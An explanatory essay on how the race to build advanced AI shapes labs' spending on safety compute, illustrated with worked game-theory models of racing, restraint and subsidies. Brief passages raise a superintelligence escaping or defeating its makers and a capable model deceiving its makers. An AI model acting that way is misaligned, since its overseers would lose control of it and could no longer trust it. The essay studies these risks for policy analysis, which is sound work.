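# How competition to build advanced AI affects safety spending, computing power and jobs

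## The race to build advanced AI and the resources it divides

The AI race is the competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and to benefit from them first. It draws on a limited supply of chips, electricity, money and skilled people. While a company is using a chip to make its models more powerful, it cannot use that chip to serve customers or test whether a model is dangerous. Critics fear that competition displaces safety work. Some of those competing respond that it can also reward developers whose models customers trust.

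### Players and prizes

A handful of American companies build the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, covers the five largest: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI. Such companies are called frontier labs. They sell to many of the same customers and raise money from many of the same investors.

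The labs are competing for commercial leadership. Anthropic has put the revenue theoretically open to it at $30 trillion. Karpf (2026) treats that figure as a boast in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. The labs need to earn a profit on that money, so they have to outpace one another and keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often for less.

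Governments want military and political advantage from the same technology. The US Department of War (2026) bases its AI strategy on an executive order that makes American dominance in AI official policy, for purposes that include "economic competitiveness, and national security." Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reproduces a passage in which Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wrote to his commanders that "speed wins" and that they must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its makers intend.

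Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, describes two ways a government could turn a better model into power. The government could automate surveillance and repression that now depend on human enforcers, and it could deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

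Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this kind of argument more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long, and why they should matter so much more than manufacturing, energy and alliances. The Mythos example partly answers his questions, since a head start in finding software flaws is very useful to an attacker. But defenders can use the same tool. Anthropic reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with access to the model than in all of 2025. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs for customers, so it has a commercial reason to want them held back.

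China's goals in this race are somewhat different. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in factories and robots, and do not aim at artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any mental work a person can). Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about general intelligence, but their best models trail the American ones by several months or more, and they have less capital and far less compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train, study and run AI models).

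This may not take much pressure off an American lab, because the lab acts on what it believes about its rivals, whether or not they want the same thing. Anthropic objects to the word "race" for a different reason, which is that there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. But a contest without a finish line is still a race if reaching a capability before rivals brings a gain that reaching it at the same time would not. A few months of exclusive access to a better model can be such a gain for a company or an army.

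The commercial and military races intensify each other. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth's memo, which describes the military race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". Competition between states can also put pressure on companies. Anthropic expects that if Chinese labs drew level, private firms in both countries would feel pushed to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. An American lab that cuts a test short may therefore be responding to a domestic competitor, to China, or to a domestic competitor while using China as an excuse.

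### How a lab divides its compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, while the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX are allotted theirs by their parent companies. Each lab has a fixed amount to divide on any given day. Some goes to inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Some goes to capability research, which is meant to make models more powerful. The rest goes to safety research, which is meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm, for example by checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users.

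Capability research involves much more than training the models that companies release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three companies' research and development compute that went into the final training runs for released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to running experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. The estimates have wide margins of error and do not separate safety research from other work. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

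A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute and gives 60 to customers, 35 to capability research and 5 to safety research. If its managers want a sixth unit for safety, they must take it from customers, take it from capability research or acquire more compute.

| Source of the extra unit | Inference | Capability research | Safety research | Total | Safety share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
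| Before the change | 60 | 35 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Customers | 59 | 35 | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Capability research | 60 | 34 | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| New purchase | 60 | 35 | 6 | 101 | 5.9% |

Taking computing power away from customers immediately reduces revenue. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Taking computing power away from capability research delays the next model, and rivals may reach the same capabilities first.

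Labs can buy more compute for safety instead of diverting what they already have, and they do buy compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives an idea of the scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the leading American labs together probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025, which leaves more to bid for. But a new unit could equally well serve customers or speed up the next model. The true cost of using it for safety is what it would have earned in those uses, and competition raises that cost.

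By contrast, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require labs to spend, for example, at least 70% of compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. The invented lab would have to cut capability research from 35 units to 5. The project's researchers concede that a regulator would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, because most research is likely to be a mixture. They would require labs to publish nearly everything that comes out of the safety allocation, so a lab that used it for capability research would give its results to competitors. The difficulty of separating the two kinds of research also makes any safety share that a lab reports about itself ambiguous.

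### When speed and safety conflict

Testing takes time, and a leading lab doesn't have much before others catch up. According to the same Epoch AI newsletter, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. A lab that held a finished model back for four months might release it into a market where a free model did about as well. The lab would probably lose somewhat less of its lead than that, because followers learn partly by training on the leader's output (distillation), so a delayed release delays them too. The AI Futures Project counts this as a point in favor of slowing American labs, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy.

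Staff and chips are the other source of conflict. An engineer who builds tests for dangerous behavior could be building the next model instead, and large experiments of either sort need the same machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive says that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" and that investing in safety is no longer enough (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to hold back the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Over 1,000 employees of frontier labs had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately keeping frontier research below its maximum speed. They may have appealed to the government because they believed no lab would slow down alone.

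Much safety work costs a lab little, though, and some of it is profitable. A model that ignores instructions or invents results is both hazardous and a bad product, so research that fixes these faults makes it safer and more useful. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the possible consequences of a serious failure: lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and the loss of business customers' trust. A lab that skips a month of testing may later lose more than a month to such problems.

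Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes how hiring can spread responsible practices between AI companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This is a first-hand account, but he has a stake in its being true and gives no count of the practices that spread this way. He admits that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

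The size of the conflict depends on what a lab is asked to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1% or 2% in its race with China, which is small compared with its large lead in compute. That may well be right for testing and reporting rules, but labs behave as if a pause of several months would set them back a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only along with the rest of the industry. On his reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve AI that improves AI.

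### The missing comparison case

The share of its resources that a lab devotes to safety can fall for reasons other than competition. The lab may have gained many customers, safety researchers may have found cheaper methods, or managers may have changed their minds about the danger, and any of these could change the share even if the lab had no rivals. The effect of competition is the difference between what the lab does with rivals and what it would have done in the same year without them, but nobody can observe what it would have done without them.

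Comparing different labs does not solve this problem. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. This might be because those labs were trying to catch up with a leader, but they also had less money and fewer chips and were subject to a different government, and those differences might explain it too.

Even the direction of change depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. Suppose the invented lab grows at that rate for one year, from 100 units of compute to 400, and most of the new compute goes to customers.

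| | Inference | Capability research | Safety research | Total | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 100 | 5% | 12.5% |
| Year 2 | 304 | 84 | 12 | 400 | 3% | 12.5% |

Safety compute has grown 2.4 times while total compute has grown 4 times, so the safety share is now 5% × 2.4 ÷ 4, or 3%. A critic can correctly report that the lab cut its safety share by two fifths, and the lab can correctly reply that it more than doubled its safety research. The ratio of safety research to capability research has not changed. Which figure matters most depends on how danger grows. If making models safe is a problem of roughly fixed size, the most important figure is the 12 units of safety compute. If every advance in capability brings new hazards, the ratio to capability research is more informative, and the share of all compute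 may mislead because it falls whenever the lab gains customers.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the race. Without rivals, the lab might have raised less money and reached only 200 units of compute in the second year, with 10 for safety. Competition would then have lowered safety's share of compute by two percentage points but added two units of safety research. Or the lab might have reached 400 units anyway and given safety 20, in which case competition reduced safety research by 8 units. The lab's records would show 12 units out of 400 in both cases. Separating the effects of the two races would require two more hypothetical labs, one with American rivals but no Chinese competition and one with Chinese competition but no American rivals.

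Researchers have tried to fill the gap in several ways. In a game model, they can remove a rival and hold everything else fixed, which shows the direction of competition's effect under stated assumptions but not the size of its effect on a real company. Simulations attach numbers to such assumptions and are only as reliable as those numbers. Experiments come closest to a true comparison because the experimenter decides who faces a rival, but the players have far less at stake than a lab does. Races in other fields had real stakes, but they differed from AI in ways that nobody can hold constant. Spending records show what companies and governments did, but not why. Decisions made under pressure offer some evidence of why, though executives have an interest in blaming their rivals. Investment data show where chips and capital went. Employment studies can measure a data center's effect on local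 jobs by comparing places that got one with similar places that did not, but they don't show how much of the construction the race caused.

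## Game models in which speed and safety share one budget

A game model replaces real labs with a few invented players and specifies what each can do and what it can gain or lose. The modeler then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Most models of the AI race assume that speed and safety draw on the same budget, so a player that spends more on precautions slows itself down.

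### A lead as a safety budget

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

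A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.5. The follower could match that only by giving up all precautions, which would make a disaster certain if it won. If the leader instead chooses 0.4, its score falls to 0.4, and the follower can win with any safety level below 0.1. The follower then competes, because doing so gives it almost a 10% chance of success and staying behind gives it none. The leader therefore keeps its safety level no higher than its lead of 0.3, and at that level the chance of disaster is 70%.

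The general rule is *s* = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. If enmity is 0.5, the same leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower now gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the leader's success, as much as it could get by cutting corners to win.

Enmity is one way a race between states could differ from a race between companies. Two American labs probably have less to fear from each other's success than two rival armies do, so a team with the same lead would choose more safety in the commercial race. The model doesn't distinguish between states and companies.

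Armstrong and colleagues also varied how much the teams know. They drew capabilities evenly from a range between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. When nobody knows any team's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a disaster that becomes more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, with *n* teams in the race. Gain and cost balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). With full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

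| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row, but the reason depends on what the teams know. A team that knows nothing has a smaller chance of winning when there are five teams, so it has less to lose by being careless. When every team knows everything, having five teams puts more of them near the top of the range, and the average lead shrinks from 0.67 to 0.33.

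Adding teams can, however, lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two. If capability matters a great deal (µ = 10), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

The effect of information surprised the three researchers. In their model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. This result may not be very robust. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which publishing capabilities lowers the risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Today's labs can test each other's released models but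 not the unreleased ones, so they fall between the second and third rows.

### More firms and a prize not worth winning

In *Racing to the Precipice*, luck determines a team's capability, but real labs build theirs with chips and staff that they could have used for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Resources spent on speed raise a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while those spent on safety delay AGI but lower the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone.

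They find that fragmentation, meaning that more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, shifts resources from safety to speed. A simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose *n* equal firms each put a fraction *f* of their resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all speed spending. If it wins, the result is safe with probability 1 − *f*. A firm gets nothing if it loses or if the result is a disaster. A firm that raises *f* takes its extra chance of winning from its rivals, and it can take more when they account for more of the speed spending. In equilibrium *f* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), so two firms put a third of their resources into speed, three put in 40%, and ten put in 47%. The chance of disaster equals *f*, so it rises from 33% with two firms to 47% with ten, even though total resources are the same.

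As more firms join the race, the chance of doom can rise until winning is no longer worthwhile. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and doom means a loss of 400 for every firm, whether or not it took part. If the chance of doom is 10%, winning has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. At 25%, the expected value is 75 − 100 = −25, so a firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm can expect −100 from losing and only −25 from winning, so it keeps racing. The expected value of winning becomes negative when the chance of doom passes 20%, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size.

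Dziuda gives the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, saying that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out of the market, so the firm may as well try to win. This argument holds only if one firm's withdrawal would barely reduce the danger, which is more plausible for the fifth lab in a race than for one of two.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the race is below or above the critical size. Below it, they lower the chance that AGI, once it arrives, ends in doom, because a firm with few rivals can put more into both safety and capability. Above it, they raise that chance, presumably because each firm is mainly trying to stop someone else from winning and uses the extra resources to keep up. A government that limits compute could therefore make a race among many labs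 safer but a race between two labs more dangerous.

The economists examined several other policies, each of which improves welfare in some conditions but not all:

- Consolidation leaves fewer firms and so less pressure to hurry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though she accepts that competition usually benefits consumers.
- A firm that can bind itself to a slower, safer approach gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. The promise has to be credible, because a firm that secretly kept racing would gain from its rivals' caution.
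- A public project that puts safety ahead of speed offers a safer route to AGI and makes private competitors more cautious.

The model could also explain why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds every developer equally lets a firm be careful without falling behind. Amodei's appeal for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with this explanation, but also with sincere alarm, and the model provides no way to distinguish the two motives.

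Additional rivals do not add danger in every model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the players' survival is at risk if their unsafe activity passes a threshold that none of them knows. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but further entrants make the players less reckless. All players settle on the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. Polborn later co-wrote the paper that found the opposite effect of adding competitors, and the results differ because the two models represent the danger differently. Anyone forecasting that a sixth frontier lab would make the race more dangerous therefore needs to judge whether risk builds up gradually or arises only past an unknown threshold.

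### Cheaper compute and subsidies for safety

Economists often model a race as a contest, in which each player spends resources for a chance of winning. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, used this approach to look for public policies that could prevent an AGI arms race. Jensen and colleagues use a contest to study a more specific way to influence a race, changing the price of compute.

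In their model each lab buys compute at a price *r* and splits it between performance (*X*p) and safety (*X*s). Compute turns into results as follows:

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*p^β

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*s^α × *p*^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The important exponent is the remaining one, θ, because a more powerful model is harder to make safe when θ is positive, while safety improves along with performance when it is negative.

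A lab's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all labs. In the basic version, each lab has its own chance of avoiding disaster, *s*/(1 + *s*), and the world is safe only if every lab avoids it. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and every lab loses *d* if there is one. Labs also pay for all the compute they use.

When the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. Compute then becomes cheaper, and the lab doubles its spending on both speed and safety. If θ is 1.5, its odds change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or 0.84, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 77%. If θ is 0.5, the factor is 1.19 and the chance rises to 83%. The share of compute the lab devotes to safety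 stays the same either way, so it can't be used to tell whether the world has become safer.

Jensen and colleagues then let a government charge labs different prices for compute. If one lab gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can make its model almost perfectly safe. A smaller subsidy can do harm, since the favored lab may use it to go faster while its rivals cut safety to keep up. The good outcome also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A real lab with no serious rivals would still earn more from a better model, and might keep using its cheap compute to improve performance.

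Whether to subsidize a lab, and which one, depends partly on θ. In one set of cases, one lab is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidized lab pays half the normal price. If θ is fairly high, it is best to subsidize the stronger lab, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on it. If θ is very high, it is better to subsidize neither. If θ is low and either lab can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the weaker lab, because a wide gap would push that lab to cut corners on safety.

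A government might also want to favor the lab that worries more about safety. This works when one lab believes safety is very hard to achieve, its competitor thinks it is very easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. It often fails when the labs differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A subsidy for the cautious lab then leads the reckless one to drop more precautions, and the cautious lab may not be able to offset this. Helping the reckless lab can be safer, because that lab no longer has to hurry and the cautious lab won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

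These results come from a computer search, not from proofs. The program repeatedly adjusts each lab's spending in response to the other's until neither would gain by changing it. Jensen and colleagues then checked each claim at many combinations of parameter values. They call the claims robust observations about the model, which seems fair, but nobody has measured θ for a real lab's safety research.

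### A state that measures itself against its rival

Governments have reasons to race that have nothing to do with sales. In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The multiplier ψ, called the rivalry coefficient, measures how much a rival's progress hurts a state. Catalini and colleagues assume that work on alignment slows capability growth, so a state that pauses for safety loses ground if its rival carries on. They conclude that, whenever ψ is above zero, both states reduce alignment to the lowest level they can tolerate, which is lower than they would choose together.

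The conclusion is plausible, but the coefficient ψ matters less in the formula than this suggests. A state controls only its own capability, and each extra unit of capability adds one unit of security whatever the value of ψ. In the formula, safety only slows a state down, so even a state that cared nothing about its rival would cut safety to the minimum.

Adding a cost for danger shows what the coefficient does change. Suppose a state reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 8 if it slows down, and each racing state creates an expected loss of 1 point for itself and 1 for its rival. The point that lands on the rival is a hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others, and which it therefore ignores. A state's result is then:

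| | No rivalry (ψ = 0) | Rivalry (ψ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both states race | 8 | 3 |
| Both slow down | 8 | 4 |
| Only this state slows down | 7 | 2 |
| Only the rival slows down | 9 | 5 |

Racing is better by one point in both columns, whatever the rival does, so both states race. With rivalry, each ends up a point worse off than if both had slowed down, while without rivalry they end up no worse off. The rivalry coefficient therefore doesn't change what either state does, but it means both would gain from an agreement to slow down.

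Stronger rivalry lowers the safety that a state chooses only if falling behind does more than subtract a few points. Catalini and colleagues argue something similar in words, saying that strategic defeat looks immediate to a government, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. If there is a point at which the stronger state can dominate the weaker one, a government that fears reaching it will give up precautions. Enmity works this way in *Racing to the Precipice*, where there is only one winner and a higher *e* directly reduces the safety level that the leader chooses.

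Catalini and colleagues apply the same inequality to competing labs. The mathematics is the same whether ψ stands for an army's fear or a company's, so a low level of safety in the model could come from either race. Determining which one produced it would require separate measurements of how much states and companies lose when a rival gets ahead.

### Business customers who pay for safer models

In all the models so far, safety uses resources without helping a competitor win. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead starts with businesses that buy access to an AI model and lose money when it misbehaves. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies use customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer one.

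The game has four steps. The company that provides the model decides how much safety training to give it. Each agency bargains with the provider over a fee. The agencies then add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* ÷ (safety training data)^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the cost of imperfect training, and β says how quickly accidents decline with more data. Data from the provider count for less than the agency's own because they fit its business less well. An agency keeps adding data until it reaches a target of

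(β × *b* × *A* ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of data and *A* is the amount of profit the agency loses when its costs rise. (This *A* has nothing to do with the one in the compute model.) If the provider's training already meets the target, the agency adds nothing.

Competition enters through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agency counts this as a gain, but it is only a transfer within the industry, so agencies invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit. With two agencies selling very similar services (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas put the target about 35% above the coordinated level. The incentive to take business from rivals also drives firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but there it pushes them toward speed, whereas here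 it pushes them toward safety because safer service attracts business.

More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because it also shrinks profits, and a firm with fewer sales gains less from avoiding accidents. If the same two agencies sold almost unrelated services, each would set a target about 7% higher than under close competition. So closely competing agencies invest more than a coordinated pair would, but less than two agencies that hardly compete. Whether the model supports competition depends on which of these two cases close competition is compared with.

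The provider has weaker incentives because its training helps every agency, but it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains separately, so they don't. A legal minimum for safety never lowers investment in this model, but a very strict one could cut profits so far that agencies stop using AI or the provider leaves the market. A subsidy to the provider avoids that problem but uses public money.

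### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The main version of the customer-demand model has a single provider, so it has no race between labs. It can show that OpenAI's business customers want safer models, but not that OpenAI would still supply them if delaying a release meant losing those customers to Anthropic. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller failures, such as toxic language and bad advice. His results are therefore compatible with a dangerous race among the labs.

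Much of the remaining disagreement is about the value of θ in the compute model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers the score by a full unit. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training does not make a model less useful, which corresponds to a θ of zero or below. Jensen and colleagues allow for both possibilities and give self-driving cars as a case where buyers insist on both safety and performance. They also cite research in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. This research supports a low θ for everyday good behavior but provides little evidence on whether it would be harder to stop a much more capable model from deceiving its makers.

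The size of the loser's share matters too. A team that narrowly loses in *Racing to the Precipice* gets nothing of its own, while a travel agency that falls slightly behind loses a few customers. Today's AI market looks more like the travel agency's, since several labs earn money at once. A capability that let its first owner lock out everyone else would bring the market closer to the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

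Most of these games also have players choose only once, without responding to each other. When firms can choose their timing, a rival can delay deployment as well as hasten it. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but firms may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experiments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms pause until safety catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a calibrated simulation to estimate the size of competition's effect.

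The most important assumption in practice is about who bears the harm when something goes wrong. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot makes mistakes, and its customers can leave. A catastrophe would harm everyone, including careful labs, and no customer could punish the lab responsible afterward. Competition may therefore increase safety work that buyers notice, such as making models follow instructions and stop inventing facts, while reducing work on dangers that buyers never see. A lab could then report that it spends a steady share of its compute on safety research while neglecting the dangers that most worry its critics.

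## Game models in which racers can hold back

A developer that fears a disaster may choose to slow down, but the benefit depends on what its rivals do. Everyone is safer if they hold back too, but if they carry on, the cautious developer may face the same danger from a weaker position.

### Two kinds of dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy research organization RAND, models the race as a single choice by each of two states. Each state either develops AGI at a normal pace or races, which diverts resources from reducing risks. The first state to develop AGI receives a prize *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. States that choose the same speed have equal chances of being first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to *x*, which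 is less than half. If either state races, both bear a cost *c* from the added danger.

Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 25% and *c* = 1. A state that races against a cautious rival can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. Its results in all four cases are:

| Cost of danger = 1 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 6 | 3 |
| This state races | 7 | 5 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium.

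If the cost of the danger rises to 4, the results change:

| Cost of danger = 4 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 6 | 0 |
| This state races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state now does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a state whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The second name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

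The game changes from one kind to the other when *c* passes (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the amount a state adds to its expected prize by racing against a cautious rival. In this example, that amount is 2. Compared with racing, a state that holds back gains *c* − 2 if its rival also holds back and loses 2 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back when it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 2/*c*. This threshold is 50% when *c* is 4 and 10% when *c* is 20.

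One government's fear is not enough to prevent a race. If one government puts the cost at 1 and the other puts it at 4, the less worried government races in any case, and the more worried one then does better to race too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, and that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer added more than 2 points to the cost, a government would do better to hold back even if the other raced.

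### Which dilemma the United States and China face

Abraham and colleagues leave open which game the two countries are playing, because it depends on what their governments believe. If both believe that the gains from being first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both come to fear a catastrophe more than they value those gains, cooperation can last, as long as each can check what the other is doing.

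In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, is a trust dilemma. They start with the case for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons. A government that believes this will think it must win, and it may doubt that a rival would keep a promise not to build superintelligence. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended that the US pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

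A country can have reason to race even if it sees a serious risk of losing control of what it builds. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. But if inspections could bring the 20% below 10%, the United States would be safer holding back.

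The main argument is that the belief that motivates the race also makes it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear arsenal, the countries under threat would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If it could defeat a great power's army, it could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it could also overthrow their own government. A state that takes these dangers seriously should prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and should race only if it expects others to.

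This is a good reply to anyone who expects total military dominance, but a weaker one to a government that wants a large economic lead and considers a disaster unlikely. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a disaster −9, and a world without superintelligence 0. Building superintelligence alone is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 10%. If a disaster is worth −99, the chance has to be below 1%. Much of the dispute over which game this is depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

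If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about adoption than about AGI, they see less value in being first, which makes restraint more attractive to them. But an American government that still saw the situation as a prisoner's dilemma would race anyway, and China would then have a reason to respond.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking compliance because they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that outsiders could see and tell apart from civilian ones. Their claim that outsiders could see the data centers is more convincing than their claim that outsiders could tell them apart. A lab can serve customers and train its next model on the same chips, so inspectors would learn little from a photograph of the building about how fast the research inside was going.

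### Firms that can watch each other and wait

States in the RAND tables choose once, without seeing each other's choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other do so. Each firm advances its capability at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or society's readiness, rises at a fixed rate *g* that is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk generally grows as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

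A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a lower rate β. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is fear of a disaster. Each firm can race at full speed or pace, which means letting its capability rise only as fast as the threshold.

Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half the maximum speed and that the risk is the same at any distance above it. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace.

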